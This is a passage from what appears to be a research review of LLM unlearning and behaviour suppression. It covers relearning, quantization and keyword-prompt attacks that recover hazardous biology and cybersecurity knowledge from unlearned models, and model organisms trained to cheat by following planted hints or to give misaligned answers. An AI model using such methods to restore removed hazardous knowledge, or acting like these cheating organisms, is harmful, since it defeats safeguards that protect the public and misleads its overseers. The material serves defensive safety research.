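As before, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2σ(β log[π(x) / π₀(x)]), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. For example, if β is 0.1 and each token in a 100-token text has dropped to 63% of its original probability, the whole text is about 10²⁰ times less likely and the multiplier is 0.02. Training therefore slows before it wrecks the model, though the loss still doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

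Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations. For each token t of the forget text, it pushes the activations h(t) at a chosen layer towards a random direction u, scaled by a constant c:

loss = Σ ‖h(t) − c u‖²

A second term keeps the activations on the retain set close to their original values. Later layers receive scrambled input whenever the forbidden subject comes up.

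All of these losses can fall without any change to the weights that store the knowledge. Gradient ascent and NPO penalise the model's output text, and RMU penalises its intermediate activations, so training could lower these losses by blocking or scrambling knowledge that the model still has.

### Telling hidden knowledge from new learning

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune an unlearned model on a little data to see how much of the removed knowledge returns. If the data contains the forgotten facts, the model may simply have learned them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem.

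To test whether unlearning removes knowledge or suppresses it, researchers used facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They divided the facts into five groups of 157, applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. If the knowledge is gone, retraining on four groups shouldn't help with the fifth. It should help if unlearning taught the model a general habit of not producing such facts, because retraining should break that habit for all the facts.

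The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods: gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The researchers set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate for knowledge from pre-training was above 88% with every method, across the event dates, academic subjects and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This measure slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model that knows nothing can still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original's accuracy above guessing.

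Two further experiments support the view that the knowledge was hidden. In one, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned a set of invented people's birthdays. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays never exceeded 31.2%, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about them. In the other, they made sure the knowledge was still there. They taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, then froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised it to 83%.

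Invented birthdays are more independent of each other than real facts are, so the first of these experiments doesn't fully rule out that guessing helped in the others. But the result for academic subjects makes guessing an unlikely explanation, because retraining on four groups of subjects brought back answers in a fifth group chosen to have little in common with them.

Facts that a model had learned through fine-tuning were easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates under 35%, which is close to guessing if the original model scored near 100%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge only superficially, much as Jain and colleagues found for new abilities. Benchmarks such as TOFU first teach a model about fictitious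 authors and then test whether it can forget them, so a method might pass such a test and still fail on knowledge from pre-training.

The test can also miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test works only for separate facts, because practising one part of a skill such as programming would help with the rest.

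### More methods, nearly the same end point

By September 2026, developers had many more unlearning methods. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 of them to four models, then tried to reverse the effects of 11 by fine-tuning on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B after unlearning and after this relearning. SimNPO and Adaptive-RMU are variants of NPO and RMU.

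| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8% | 44.2% | 65.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% → 69.7% | 27.3% → 42.5% | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 27.6% → 42.9% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% → 69.8% | 39.3% → 45.3% | 64.1% → 65.7% |
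| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

This attack lacks Deeb and Roger's safeguard, so the 50 documents could contain some of the answers. But the biology test alone has 1,273 questions, and it would be a strange coincidence if new learning from so few documents brought five differently damaged models to within about a point of the original model's score.

On three of the four models, accuracy recovered most under the methods that had looked best before relearning. The table suggests a simpler explanation than stronger unlearning being more fragile. Accuracy ends up near the original score with every method, so it rises most where it had been pushed down furthest. Adaptive-RMU and DPO removed nearly the same amount of knowledge, although they differed greatly in how well they hid it.

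Gradient ascent appears to resist relearning only because it ruined the model, which now does little better than guessing on general knowledge as well. A low recovery rate therefore means little unless the model still works. With three other methods, there was also no lost knowledge to recover, because they had barely changed this model.

The same method gave a different result on another model, Zephyr 7B. Gradient ascent had cut Zephyr's general knowledge score from 60.4% to 26.3%. Fine-tuning on the 50 documents raised that score to 54.5% and increased accuracy on the hazardous questions by 16.5 points. Ataee and Triantafillou interpret this as partial repair of a collapsed model rather than specific recovery of the targeted knowledge. The result also suggests that the collapse had hidden the general knowledge without destroying it, because 50 documents on hazardous subjects could not have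 taught the model so much about other subjects.

The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, doesn't fit the pattern because most unlearning methods didn't lower its accuracy on the hazardous questions. Of the 11 methods that the researchers tried to reverse, only Adaptive-RMU lowered it, reducing the biology score from 81.5% to 74.5%. Relearning then raised the model's average score on biology and cybersecurity by 6 points, slightly more than unlearning had lowered it.

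### Why relearning is so easy

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on which activation directions unlearning changes. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and split them into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The first few, dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor components accounted for the rest.

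Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant components. To see how much of this movement relearning reversed, Xiao and colleagues calculated for each component

recovery = (position after unlearning − position after relearning) / (position after unlearning − original position)

A value of 1 means the activations fully reverted. The value was often above 0.9 for dominant components and much lower for minor ones.

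They explain the difference with an approximation in which a network responds to small weight changes along straight lines. Under that assumption, recovery along a component with variance s after T steps of relearning is roughly

1 − exp(−c s T)

for some constant c. Suppose relearning has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed only about 2%. Dominant components reflect what many texts on a subject have in common, so retraining on almost any of those texts pushes the activations back along them. Minor components depend more on the particular text. This would also explain how retraining on some facts can restore others.

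Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so training can no longer reduce the loss just by changing the activations along those components. The researchers tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure, and the table shows accuracy on the held-out facts after relearning. The basic method trains the MLP blocks to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from the weight updates instead of from the activations used to calculate the loss.

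| Facts | Original model | Basic method | With MCU | With CIR | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6% | 55.8% | 52.0% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 58.8% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Event dates | 68.4% | 51.5% | 49.5% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

MCU alone helps only a little. With RMU on the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning dropped only from 54.6% to 53.9%, and general knowledge fell by 3.5 points. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and adding MCU to it lowers accuracy by another 3 to 9 points. Using both gives far better results than any of the earlier tests, with accuracy after relearning not far above guessing and general knowledge within about a point of the original model's 65.1%.

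Xiao and colleagues also report how much accuracy rose during relearning, a measure that makes MCU look better than it is. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy rose 17.0 points with CIR alone and 5.7 points with both techniques. About half of that difference arises because the model trained with both started relearning at a higher score, 25.9% instead of 20.2%.

Experiments give the explanation some support. When the researchers removed 32 components from the middle of the order instead of the 32 most dominant directions, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning was 36.9%. When they removed 32 random directions, it was 37.6%. Neither result differs much from CIR alone, so the choice of directions matters. The number of directions can also matter, since removing only two made the result on the biology questions worse than CIR alone (36.7%, compared with 29.7%).

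### Return without further training

Some unlearned knowledge comes back without any change to the weights. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much each word of a question contributes to the answer, before and after unlearning. They deleted each word in turn and checked how far the answer's log probability dropped, for six unlearning methods and three models.

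One question was what pay rise health workers in Scotland had accepted. Before unlearning, the model gave the right answer, 6.5%, and relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". Afterwards it answered 7% and no longer relied on those words. Across the questions about news articles, the models still focused on the original keywords in 69.6% of cases where they continued to answer correctly, but in only 35.4% of cases where they no longer did.

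The researchers then added a short instruction to focus on the original keywords, and the models again answered many of the questions whose answers they had apparently lost. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions, because the researchers tried several sets of keywords per question. Finding the keywords also required the original model, which an attacker might not have. But the instruction didn't contain the answers, so the models must have kept at least part of the knowledge.

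This is a residual route, since unlearning blocked the plain question but left another way of asking open. The format of a question may provide one too. Ataee and Triantafillou report that after NPO, Qwen3-32B gave each token of the hazardous biology texts a probability about 10⁴⁰ times lower on average than before. Yet it answered 83.0% of the multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly, compared with 81.5% before unlearning. They don't settle why the two measurements disagree, but training a model not to write certain texts evidently doesn't guarantee that it will fail a test on their subject.

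Newer methods can block some of these ways of recovering unlearned knowledge. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) trains a model to be uncertain about each next token of the forget text, and stops training on a token once the model is uncertain enough about it. The method held up well against rephrased questions and jailbreaks, but fine-tuning the model on the original forget data weakened its effect. The fine-tuning result is hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning could reteach the material even to a model that had truly lost it.

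Quantization can also bring knowledge back. Companies often use it to make a model smaller and cheaper to run by lowering the numerical precision of the weights. Ataee and Triantafillou cite an earlier study in which it restored supposedly unlearned knowledge, probably because unlearning changes many weights so slightly that rounding erases the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, for example, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.3. No training takes place, so this isn't a relapse in the strict sense, but it too relies on knowledge that never left the model. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether MCU withstands quantization.

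### Old knowledge or a new route

In most of the relearning results, the model relapses by using its original knowledge again. The clearest evidence comes from retraining models on material that doesn't contain the tested facts, as Deeb and Roger did. Ataee and Triantafillou also cite work in which fine-tuning on the retain set alone recovered forgotten knowledge, and another study in which a single step of fine-tuning was enough. Training that short, or on unrelated data, gives the model little opportunity to learn a new way of producing the answers.

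The activations are consistent with this. Xiao and colleagues found that relearning reversed most of the change that unlearning had made along the dominant components, whereas a new route could have left that change in place and added something elsewhere. Their measure covers only movement back along the original path, so a new computation could also have formed alongside it. Ataee and Triantafillou similarly warn that a large change in their own internal measurements, which track how sensitive the weights are to a given text, could come from removal, suppression or rerouting.

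None of these studies was designed to detect rerouting in the strict sense. That would require measuring a second route before and after unlearning, and in a matched control. Relearning makes such a test harder to interpret because it directly rewards correct answers, so any new route that appeared during relearning might result more from that reward than from the earlier suppression.

The models trained with both CIR and MCU provide some evidence against easy rerouting. Like the other models, they were rewarded for correct answers during relearning, but their accuracy on the held-out facts stayed close to guessing. If networks could easily form a new route to knowledge they still had, accuracy should have recovered in these models too. Either the two techniques removed much of the knowledge, or they made it inaccessible in a way that this amount of retraining couldn't undo.

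## Suppressed behaviour that returns under later training

Suppressed behaviours, like unlearned facts, can come back after further fine-tuning. He and colleagues used several methods to suppress each fault in their two model organisms, then measured how much of it came back.

### Two planted faults

One version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, learned to cheat by following hints. Its training data was 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which included a hint pointing to a wrong option. The hint might be a line of grading code, a tag giving the "correct" answer, a professor's supposed opinion or a system note. In the example answers, the reasoning mentions the hint partway through, continues as if it hadn't, and ends with the option the hint pointed to.

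To measure cheating, the researchers asked 200 new questions with and without a cue. Among the questions the model got right without the cue, they counted how often it switched to the planted option with the cue. The model cheated 70.3% of the time after this training, but the original GPT-OSS-20B already cheated 26.1% of the time. Each rate is based on only about 100 questions, so one percentage point is roughly one question.

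Another version of the same model was trained on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used. It gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 29.5% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for the original.

To suppress cheating, the researchers used 1,000 questions with cues, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. The insecure-code fault has no cue to target, so they used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by another model.

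They compared SFT on this data with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of RL that samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. An answer with score r counts as

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. In the cheating experiment, the right answer scored +1 and the planted one −1. If one of four answers is right and three are planted, A is 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four are planted, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This probably explains why GRPO failed on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The cheating version of Qwen gave the right answer to only 9.7% of questions with cues, and GRPO left its cheating rate at 74.8%.

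### How PEARL works

Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), developed by He et al., combines GRPO with the idea behind recovery training for refusals. It has four steps, with an optional short round of SFT before the RL begins.

1. Sample 50 answers to each prompt from the faulty model and store the ones that show the fault.
2. During training, give the model three starts for each prompt. One contains no answer text, and the other two contain the opening of a stored bad answer, cut off at a random point.
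3. Let the model write several continuations from each start, and score only the text it adds.
4. Compare each score with the others from the same start, and update the model on its own text only.

Comparing scores only within each start keeps easy cases from outweighing hard ones. Suppose the model gets all four answers right from the empty start, but only one of four right after a bad opening. If all eight scores were grouped together, the one recovery would count for 0.77, the same as each easy success. Within its own group it counts for 1.73, and the four easy successes count for nothing because their scores are identical.

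### What came back

The researchers then trained the suppressed models further, either on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples in mathematics and coding or on the data that had caused the fault. The table shows cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | After suppression | After unrelated reasoning training | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
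| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating rate with every method, so PEARL's advantage after that training may come mostly from its lower starting rate. The methods differed more clearly after retraining on cheating, which raised the rate by about 20 points for PEARL and 30 for the other two. Even then, PEARL's model cheated less than the original GPT-OSS-20B.

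Training the model to continue from bad openings wasn't enough by itself to prevent cheating from returning. In a supervised version, the model learned to follow a bad opening with a fixed correction and the right answer. Its cheating rate was 8.4% after suppression and 35.4% after further training on 2,000 examples of cheating, about the same as with ordinary SFT.

PEARL's effect did not always last longest. On Qwen3-4B, the PEARL and SFT models both cheated about 7.5% of the time after training on 500 examples of cheating, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less. He et al. suggest that SFT does well when its examples can target the cue directly.

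PEARL had a much clearer advantage against the insecure-code fault. The researchers retrained the models on the data that had caused the fault, making three passes for a total of 18,000 examples. Misaligned answers rose from 3.8% to 14.8% after SFT suppression, from 3.2% to 6.3% after GRPO and from 1.0% to 1.7% after PEARL. The same model graded the answers during PEARL's training and in the final test, which could have made PEARL look better than it was, but three other judges put its final rate at 0.5% or less.

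PEARL also sampled up to three times as many answers as GRPO. In a separate comparison on the insecure-code fault, GRPO ended at 3.22% with 8 answers per prompt and 1.50% with 24, while PEARL ended at 0.12% with 24. More sampling therefore accounts for about half the gap, and the bad openings seem to account for the rest.

Unrelated reasoning training did not bring the insecure-code fault back. In the model suppressed with SFT, the rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9% after this training. The cheating result went the other way, but in both cases the SFT model moved towards the original GPT-OSS-20B, which often followed hints and rarely gave misaligned answers. Qwen fits this pattern less well, because cheating in the model that GRPO had failed to fix fell from 74.8% to 5.2% after the unrelated training, far below the original Qwen's 19.8%. The reasoning examples evidently discouraged cheating in Qwen,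 so they are a poor test of whether its suppression lasts.

All these tests checked whether the original trigger brought the behaviour back. He and colleagues also checked, on 30 questions, whether cheating survived in the reasoning when the final answer was right. Before suppression, the reasoning behind 33% of right answers had been heading for the planted option. After suppression, this fell to 7% or less with every method. This is some evidence that the cheating did not move from the answer into the reasoning, though the sample is small.

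### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general theory of why models might drift back like this. It proposes that fine-tuned models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to their pre-trained behaviour, because the pre-training data is much larger than the safety data.

The theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Training on several datasets is then like compressing them together with limited capacity, and the largest dataset gets most of that capacity. When a small new dataset arrives, the fit to all the old ones gets worse, but it gets worse fastest for the small ones. Ji and colleagues write this as

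F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, ΔKLᵢ is the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset, and F is the same for every dataset. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. If the pre-training data is 100,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data should worsen about 100,000 times as much.

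This result has limits. It assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call the theory's main weakness. It also describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas developers train in stages and the latest stage can have an outsized effect. Finally, it predicts only that the model loses its safety training faster than its pre-training, which is not quite the same as a pull back towards pre-training.

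In one test, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. The loss was lower when later versions were trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for one model on safety data. The two directions also use different target texts, so the loss may be lower only because earlier answers are easier to predict.

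In another test, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer but lost that safety faster before the decline levelled off. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews, whichever came first. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training data, as the theory predicts. But more capable models may also learn the new behaviour faster, which would produce the same pattern even if models had no tendency to return to their pre-trained behaviour.

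### A rebound that doesn't depend on pre-training data

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same rebound by the model's current answers instead of the size of its pre-training data. In a simplified version of their theory, the rebound during SFT is

−p₊ Σ aᵢ² + p₋ Σ bᵢ²

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of an aligned and a misaligned answer, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token within those two groups. A negative total pushes the model away from aligned answers. Suppose 95% of answers are aligned. The first term is then −0.95 if the aligned answers all begin with the same word, but only −0.0475 if they begin with 20 equally likely words. On this account, fixed refusals are fragile because they are uniform, which fits the NEST experiments on stock refusals.

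The researchers couldn't measure these forces in a real language model, so they tested the theory's predictions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets became unsafe faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Misaligned models were just as easy to reverse, and a few training steps on benign data removed most of the misbehaviour.

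Some effect of the earlier training remained even after later training reversed the behaviour. Gemma was trained on safe answers for 1,024 steps, then on unsafe answers until its safety score returned to its starting value. The typical probability of a token in the original safe answers was still about 0.35, up from 0.25 before either round of training. Models given more of the first training also relearned faster when trained on that data again. As Huang and colleagues point out, a pull towards pre-training doesn't explain this by itself, though it could act alongside another cause.

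They warn that a realigned model could therefore become misaligned again within a few steps. Results from He and colleagues don't show a realigned model becoming misaligned faster than the original model, which had never been misaligned. After they realigned the insecure-code model on secure code, training it on more insecure code raised its misalignment rate from 4.6% to 11.3% after 2,000 examples and 16.8% after 18,000. The original model's rate rose from 1.5% to 13.3% and then 26.5%. The realigned model could still have changed faster at first, before 2,000 examples, and the secure-code training may have given it some lasting protection.

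### When later training hides safety behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found when they trained a chat model to summarise messages. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to individual examples and argues that the examples worst for safety are those whose targets differ most from the safe model's predictions.

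Suppressed harmful behaviour returns much less when the later training data includes some safety examples. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 harmless instructions and rated its answers to harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4. The average was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones and 0.57 with 1,000. With 150 refusals chosen to cover different kinds of harm, it was 1.19. Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests.

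Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that training for reasoning masks a model's safety behaviour without removing it. They studied models trained on long worked solutions. On one set of harmful requests, two of these models gave harmful answers 29% of the time. Adding example refusals to the prompt cut this to 1%, but also lowered the two models' accuracy on school mathematics by 11 points.

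Li and colleagues then looked for neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for safety. Removing them made both models clearly safer, while removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. This supports the masking explanation, because deleting neurons can't teach a model to refuse. However, a model with damaged reasoning may also be less able to write a harmful answer.

The SafeReAct repair trains a small set of add-on weights so that the model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned model. It takes 300 steps on a single GPU and needs no example refusals. In four reasoning models, it cut harmful answers from 23–45% to at most 1% and lowered mathematics accuracy by no more than 2 points. In a medical model, it cut harmful answers from 66% to 6%, while accuracy on medical questions fell from 77% to 74%. Retraining on 50,000 safe answers took more than ten times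 as much compute, worked less well and cut one model's mathematics accuracy from 88% to 63%.

"Restored" may be the wrong word for three of the four reasoning models, because Li and colleagues say the DeepSeek R1 models they used did not start from safety-trained ones. OpenThinker-7B is a better test because it came from a safety-trained version of Qwen, and its rate fell from 43% to 0%. SafeReAct also trains on harmful prompts, so it may teach some new caution as well as restoring caution the model already had.

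Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, make the repair without any training. They take the refusal direction r from the original model and edit a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned one:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃

W̃ is the part of W most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength. The edit amplifies the layer's existing output along r, so it can work only if some refusal signal has survived. In a medical version of Llama 2 7B, a simpler edit that used all of W, with α at 0.015 or less, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 31% to 4%. Using the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction instead cut it only to 25%. The medical model already refused every plain harmful request in the test, so the harmless training had left it vulnerable to attacks without making it generally unsafe.

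### Is masking a general property of fine-tuning?

Later training can evidently mask safety behaviour much as safety training masks harmful abilities, probably because fine-tuning usually makes small changes to a network that already does many things. Safe behaviour has no special status under either elasticity or Huang and colleagues' theory, so the same small change that brings back harmful behaviour in one model might bring back refusals in another.

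But this evidence comes from fairly brief fine-tuning of open models, mostly with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Huang and colleagues' theory covers only SFT on limited data, and Jain and colleagues found that higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying ability. Quick relapse also doesn't seem inevitable, since three passes through the insecure-code data hardly affected PEARL's model, though PEARL may only have hidden the fault better.

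## New internal routes that form under continued training pressure

A suppressed behaviour can return through a mechanism that the suppression left intact. But if training keeps rewarding the behaviour while a penalty suppresses its usual mechanism, the model may learn a new mechanism for producing it. A model with only two features shows why the penalty itself could speed up this learning.

### Two features that do the same job

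Suppose a classifier gives each example the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and uses the sign of s to guess a label y, which is +1 or −1. Both features always equal the label, so either would be enough. The margin m = y × s measures how firmly the classifier is right, and the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A training step then changes the second weight in proportion to

σ(−m) y x₂

where σ is the same squashing function as in the DPO loss. Because x₂ equals y, the product y x₂ is 1, and the push on the second weight is just σ(−m).

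If the first feature already gives a margin of 3, that push is about 0.05. Blocking the first feature drops the margin to 0 and raises the push to 0.5, about ten times as strong. The difference grows because the margin keeps rising while both weights train. With very small steps, the second weight takes about 24 times as long to go from 0 to 1 when the first feature is in use as when it is blocked.

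Blocking the first feature has this effect only if the second feature still helps predict the label. If x₂ matched the label only half the time, the upward and downward updates to its weight would cancel out, and the weight would stay near zero.

### Starved features and image shortcuts

This effect has a name from work on image classifiers and other simple networks. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called it gradient starvation, because a feature that a network learns early uses up the training signal for the others. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. If s₁ is the strength of feature 1 in the data and z₂ is the trained network's response to feature 2, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

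dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second when the first is the stronger of the two and some examples contain both. The proof of this assumes a very wide network that behaves almost linearly, two classes, and weak overlap between the features.

The researchers also trained a small network to separate two groups of points on a plane. When a straight line could just barely separate the groups, the network relied on horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Longer training and several standard adjustments didn't change this, but a penalty on large outputs did, because it limited the network's response to horizontal position and the response to vertical position grew. This shift was useful here because the researchers wanted the network to use both features.

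Shifting to a second feature is less welcome when that feature is another shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that reducing an image classifier's reliance on one shortcut made it rely more on others. In UrbanCars, one of their test sets, the task is to classify a car as a city car or a country car. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), each picture combines a car with a background and a second object, and the background and the object each match the right answer in 95% of the training pictures. A classifier that stops using the background can therefore still get 95% right by using the object. Both mislead in only about 20 of the 8,000 pictures, so training puts little pressure on the classifier to use the car itself.

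### Blocking the features behind emergent misalignment

In *BLOCK-EM*, the closest test in a language model, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40% on 29 prompts that tested for problems such as deception and power-seeking. The researchers wanted to prevent this broader misalignment while still letting the model learn to give bad financial advice, so they had to keep the training data the same.

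They worked with features from a sparse autoencoder that divides the activity at layer 20 of the model's 32 layers into about 131,000 directions. They used three steps to choose which features to block.

1. They compared the original and misaligned models on 44 other prompts, and kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They pushed the original model's activations in the direction of each change to see whether misbehaviour appeared, and pushed the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it went away. This left at most 80 features.
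3. They adjusted the strength of the push for each remaining feature, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept the 20 features with the strongest effects.

They then trained the original model on the same bad advice with an added penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model in training and z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original. For a feature that falls with misalignment, z and z₀ swap places. The penalty is one-sided, so if z₀ is 2, a z of 2.5 costs 0.25 but a z of 1.5 costs nothing. The researchers summed this over the 20 features, averaged it over the tokens of the training answers, multiplied it by a strength λ and added it to the ordinary SFT loss.

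With λ at 1,000, misaligned answers fell from 40% to 21%, with almost no loss of quality. With λ at 100,000, they fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were now incoherent, off topic or absurd. With layers 21 to 32 frozen, misaligned answers fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its usual level. The model still learned to give bad financial advice.

The choice of features mattered, because penalising 20 random ones did nothing. Penalising the 20 with the largest shifts, without testing their effects, helped only partly. Penalising the features chosen from the finance model also worked on six other kinds of bad training data, including bad health advice and code with security holes. On average, this cut misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Across these data sets, the method gave a better trade-off than inoculation prompting or a penalty for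 drifting from the original model.

### The return over further passes

Those results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training, misaligned answers gradually came back, even under strong penalties. With λ at 3,000, the rate reached about 32% after two passes.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not become active again on the training data. But that data was all about finance, and the penalty doesn't measure how active the features were on the test prompts, where they could in principle have become active again.

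The researchers considered three explanations. Further training might have changed what the 20 features do, so that suppressing them no longer helped. The layers after 20, which the penalty doesn't reach, might have learned to produce the misbehaviour themselves. Or the layers up to 20 might have learned to use other directions at layer 20 that have much the same effect.

The evidence that the features stayed the same is weak. After the extra training, the autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20's activity well, which suggests that its set of directions still fitted the model, but a single feature could have changed its effect on behaviour. A more direct check would be to push the model along the original 20 features after the extra training and see whether its behaviour changed as before.

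The frozen-layer test is more convincing. The researchers repeated the long training with layers 21 to 32 frozen, and misalignment still returned. Misalignment can therefore return without changes to these layers, although such changes may contribute when the layers aren't frozen.

Activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs, supports the same conclusion. For each token generated by the model in which misalignment had returned, the researchers replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's. Misaligned answers fell from about 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers kept their new weights, so those weights can't produce the misbehaviour by themselves. But the patch would remove misbehaviour carried by any direction at layer 20, old or new, so it helps locate the route but doesn't show that the route is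 new.

The researchers also patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time. Patching early layers worked better than patching late ones, but they treat this as weak evidence that the early layers matter. An early patch changes what all later layers receive from the prompt, so it might have a larger effect wherever the misbehaviour arose.

They then ran their feature search again, this time comparing the returned model with the original. It produced a new set of 20 features at layer 20 that could still influence misbehaviour. The average score was 14%, compared with 24% for the first set. The score adds the rise in misaligned answers when a feature is pushed up in the original model to the fall when it is pushed down in the faulty one. (For features that fall with misalignment, the directions are reversed.)

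This is the best evidence that other directions were available, but it doesn't show that blocking the first set strengthened them. Training on bad advice might have strengthened the new features anyway, in which case the first search missed part of the original mechanism. The researchers did not compare the new features with those of a model trained for just as long without the penalty.

Finally, the researchers blocked features from both searches together. This partly restored the protection. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 features after each pass and at each penalty strength they compared. However, the combined set had 100 features, and the improvement may come mostly from its larger size. In the single-pass experiments, larger sets generally suppressed misalignment more, and the source of the features made little difference between sets of the same size. Comparing the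 combined set with 100 features chosen without the returned model would help to separate the effect of set size from the effect of using that model.

The returning misbehaviour evidently depended on activity at or before layer 20, and probably on directions outside the blocked set. Rerouting is a plausible explanation because, according to the two-feature calculation, blocking one direction should increase the training pressure on others. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not measure whether blocking made those other directions grow more.

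Blocking more autoencoder features may also fail because an autoencoder doesn't capture all of a layer's activity. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, clamped refusal features in a model but could still restore its answers to harmful requests, mainly through activity outside the autoencoder's features. They searched for that activity deliberately, so the result shows that such a route exists but not that training would find it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, for one classifier trained on a model's activations, 74% of the signal was in the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

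### Compensation without training

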